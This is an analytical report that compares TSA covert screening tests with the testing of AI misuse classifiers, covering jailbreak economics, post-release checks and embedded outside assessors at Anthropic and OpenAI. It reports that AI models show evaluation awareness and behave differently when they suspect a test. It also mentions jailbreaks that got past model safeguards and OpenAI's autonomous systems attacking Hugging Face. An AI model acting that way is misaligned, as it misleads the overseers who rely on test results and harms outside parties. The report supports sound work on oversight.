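TSA sets a minimum detection rate for every category of explosive, because attackers can pick the one that scanners detect least often. This lesson carries over fully to classifiers, where the categories would be fields of dangerous knowledge, methods of attack and languages. It also applies to false alarms, since a low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for chemists.

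But the worst result in a large set of tests is partly bad luck. Suppose researchers try 50 methods of attack with 200 prompts each, and every method has a true success rate of 4.4 percent. The most successful method would probably score about 8 percent by chance. Testers should therefore retest that method with fresh prompts and report the second result as well. Retesting is far easier with a classifier than with a scanner, which would need another 200 trials with explosives.

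### Testing without warning

TSA officers found more threats in covert checkpoint tests when local staff ran the tests, probably because the officers recognised the testers. A simple classifier calculates its score only from the text, so the same text gets the same score whether a tester or a criminal sends it. The main reason for keeping airport tests secret therefore does not apply to the classifier itself.

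The airport lesson about unannounced tests applies to the people who handle a classifier's alarms. Employees may review an account, suspend it or start an investigation, and they may do so faster if they know a test is under way. A developer that knows which accounts belong to testers could also give them a different configuration, by accident or on purpose. Outsiders would have to use ordinary accounts to learn how the product treats an unknown attacker. They would also have to record whether the classifier blocks each request, whether anyone notices the repeated attempts, and how soon the account is closed.

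Such a test needs some protection for the testers and the public. TSA's Inspection office tells the airport's senior official just before a test begins. An AI company could similarly tell one executive, who could step in if a tester obtained something dangerous, without telling the staff who review accounts.

Outside testing of AI models usually happens earlier and openly. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models to test before release, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. These teams can find a dangerous ability in time for the company to add safeguards. But the finished product may behave differently, and the company knows about every test.

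### Models that suspect a test

The model behind a classifier may detect more than the classifier does, including signs that it is being tested. Some AI models' outputs express suspicion of this, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of testing only a finished model. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

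AI testing can have a problem like that of airport officers who spot a covert test. If a model refuses a suspicious request only because the request looks like a test, the model and its classifiers together will seem safer than they are. Testers can limit the error by recording whether the model or the classifier stopped each request, and by writing requests that resemble real traffic.

But the two are not always separate. Anthropic's probe uses numbers that Claude computes while it writes. If Claude computes different numbers when its input looks like a test, the probe's score could in principle change too.

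A classifier can also do too well on a test simply because the prompts resemble its training examples. Airports may have the same problem when officers see the same fictional bombs year after year. New prompts help with this problem, but secrecy does not.

### Checking after release

GAO concluded that neither certification nor calibration shows whether an installed scanner still detects what it should. This lesson applies only partly to a classifier, which has no components that wear out. But the software around it can fail, as in Anthropic's first bounty, when a programming error let text through after an alarm. A developer can watch for such errors by sending known harmful prompts through the live product every hour, while TSA can't run the equivalent test with live explosives in a terminal.

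An hourly check of this kind is still only a calibration, so it would reveal a broken connection but not a new jailbreak. Publicly known attack methods against aircraft changed every one to seven years after 2001, while the government learned of a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of the model's release. Classifiers therefore need people or software to keep searching for new attacks even more than scanners do.

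### Narrowing an approval

The European Commission kept the C3 scanners in use after it came to doubt them, but it limited the bottles passengers could leave in their bags. Fable 5, by contrast, went offline for everyone after the American government came to doubt the model.

The lesson carries over, but a partial restriction is possible only if the developer has prepared for one. The developer could, for example, keep a switch that sends every cybersecurity request to a weaker model, or one that accepts requests in a given field only from organisations it has already checked. Most users could then carry on as before while the developer worked on a repair. Officials would also have to accept the restriction as sufficient, which is easier if they have seen it tested.

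Expiry dates are harder to transfer, because no authority approves classifiers the way ECAC's members approve scanners. A developer could still put an end date on its own claims. For example, a statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours might expire after six months, or when the model changes. ECAC's list still includes a scanner that passed its test 16 years ago, but nobody should rely on a classifier test for nearly that long.

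### Who reads the findings, and by when?

TSA sometimes took seven months to name an office responsible for repairing a weakness, and in the shoes case DHS reportedly kept a key finding from the TSA officials who would have needed to act on it. An AI company is less likely to keep findings from its own staff who need them, since it usually trains its own classifiers and pays for the tests. But a jailbreak found by one company may also work on a competitor's models, and the competitor cannot repair them if it never hears of the jailbreak.

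Deadlines also carry over, and AI companies need them for publishing findings as well as fixing them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible, but an open-ended delay would remove the kind of pressure that the leaked 2015 results put on TSA. Developers can retrain a classifier in weeks, so they need a much shorter delay than a scanner maker would.

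### The price of a failed attempt

A traveller caught with a bomb faces arrest, but a user who is refused can often rephrase the request a second later, and software can keep doing so all day. Testers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's two-stage system, which includes a probe, and found one serious weakness. No terrorist group could try a checkpoint that many times, but a program sending one request a second could make that many attempts on a classifier in a little over two days.

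Developers can restore some of the cost of an attack by closing accounts, even if they don't improve the classifier. Suppose an attacker needs 198,000 attempts and the developer closes each account after 20. The attacker then needs 9,900 accounts, which cost about $10,000 at one dollar each. If an identity check raises the price to $50, they cost about $500,000. These prices are invented, and an attacker who rarely sets off an alarm would need far fewer accounts.

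Identity checks also take some privacy away from honest users, and criminals can pass them with stolen documents. Anthropic checks organisations that apply for Mythos, so most users don't lose this privacy.

Successful attacks also spread more easily against AI classifiers than at airports. Every bomber needs a bomb and someone to carry it through a checkpoint, but anyone can copy a published jailbreak. If one person spends 30 hours finding a jailbreak and 1,000 others copy it, the average effort is less than two minutes per user. If it is then used 50 times a day, attackers will use it 100 times if the developer takes two days to fix it, and 900 times if the fix takes 18 days. Developers should therefore publish their repair times alongside their miss rates.

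### Faster repairs

An AI developer can replace a classifier for every user on the same day, while airport scanners take much longer to fix or replace. Europe needed 15 months to clear one repaired scanner for large bottles, and TSA expects to be installing cabin-bag CT scanners until 2043. An attacker can therefore look for a small airport with old equipment, but cannot look for a user with an old classifier once the developer has replaced it for everyone.

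But a bad update also reaches everyone at once. A developer in a hurry may test the new classifier only on the jailbreak it was meant to stop and miss a weakness the update created elsewhere. One precaution is to run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic for a few days and examine the requests on which they disagree. This would delay the repair slightly, so it makes most sense when few people know about the jailbreak.

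### Attacks that developers can count

Attacks on aircraft are so rare that nobody can measure how often screening stops them or how many it deters, but AI developers see attempted misuse often enough to study it. They can learn which methods people try, how many people give up after a refusal, and whether bans reduce the number of attempts. They can also weight their test results by the real mix of attacks, though the weights become outdated when attackers change methods.

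These counts leave out attacks that raise no alarm. Reviewers could look for them by reading a random sample of conversations, but this would be slow. If one conversation in a million contained a successful attack, reviewers would have to read about three million for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals they can't see, might help estimate how many attackers a classifier misses. Suppose a classifier flags 80 attackers in a month. Investigators following other clues, such as reports from victims, find 50, of whom the classifier had flagged 40, or 80 percent. If it flagged the same share of all attackers, there were 100. The classifier and the investigators together found 90, so about ten escaped both.

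This estimate is valid only if the classifier and the investigators miss people independently. If skilled attackers evade both, the true number is higher than 100. The same kind of dependence makes it hard to judge several layers of airport security together.

### Outsiders inside the companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outside assessors work in their offices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access so that they could verify safety practices and report incidents. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise after his company's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Apollo argues that the problem behind that attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could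 not have caught it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

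Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. According to Сизов, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Three weeks later, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know more about what is missing than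 they do from the one-paragraph summary of TSA's 2017 covert tests, but they cannot check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

OpenAI chose four assessors and gave each a separate task. It named them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, details Transluce's own.

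| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests reveal deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
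| METR | Bad behaviour by a model during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will send its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Unlike the shoes finding, these will reach people with authority over the organisation that has to act.

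Critics consider OpenAI's programme too limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

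Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is socially too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic published its terms a month later, but they address only part of this criticism. METR refuses company money, but the friendships it has disclosed remain. METR also works at Anthropic by the company's consent, while the DHS inspector general has powers under federal law. Even those powers did not stop DHS from restricting the shoes finding.

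However independent these assessors are, they work more like GAO's auditors than like covert testers. The auditors read TSA's records, interviewed its staff and examined how it tested itself. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, so they will not measure how often outsiders get past the safeguards on its public products.

Access is only part of what makes a test useful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Skilled outsiders could provide both by covertly testing a public chatbot under the same rules every few months. They would need far less access than METR already has, because anyone can open an account.
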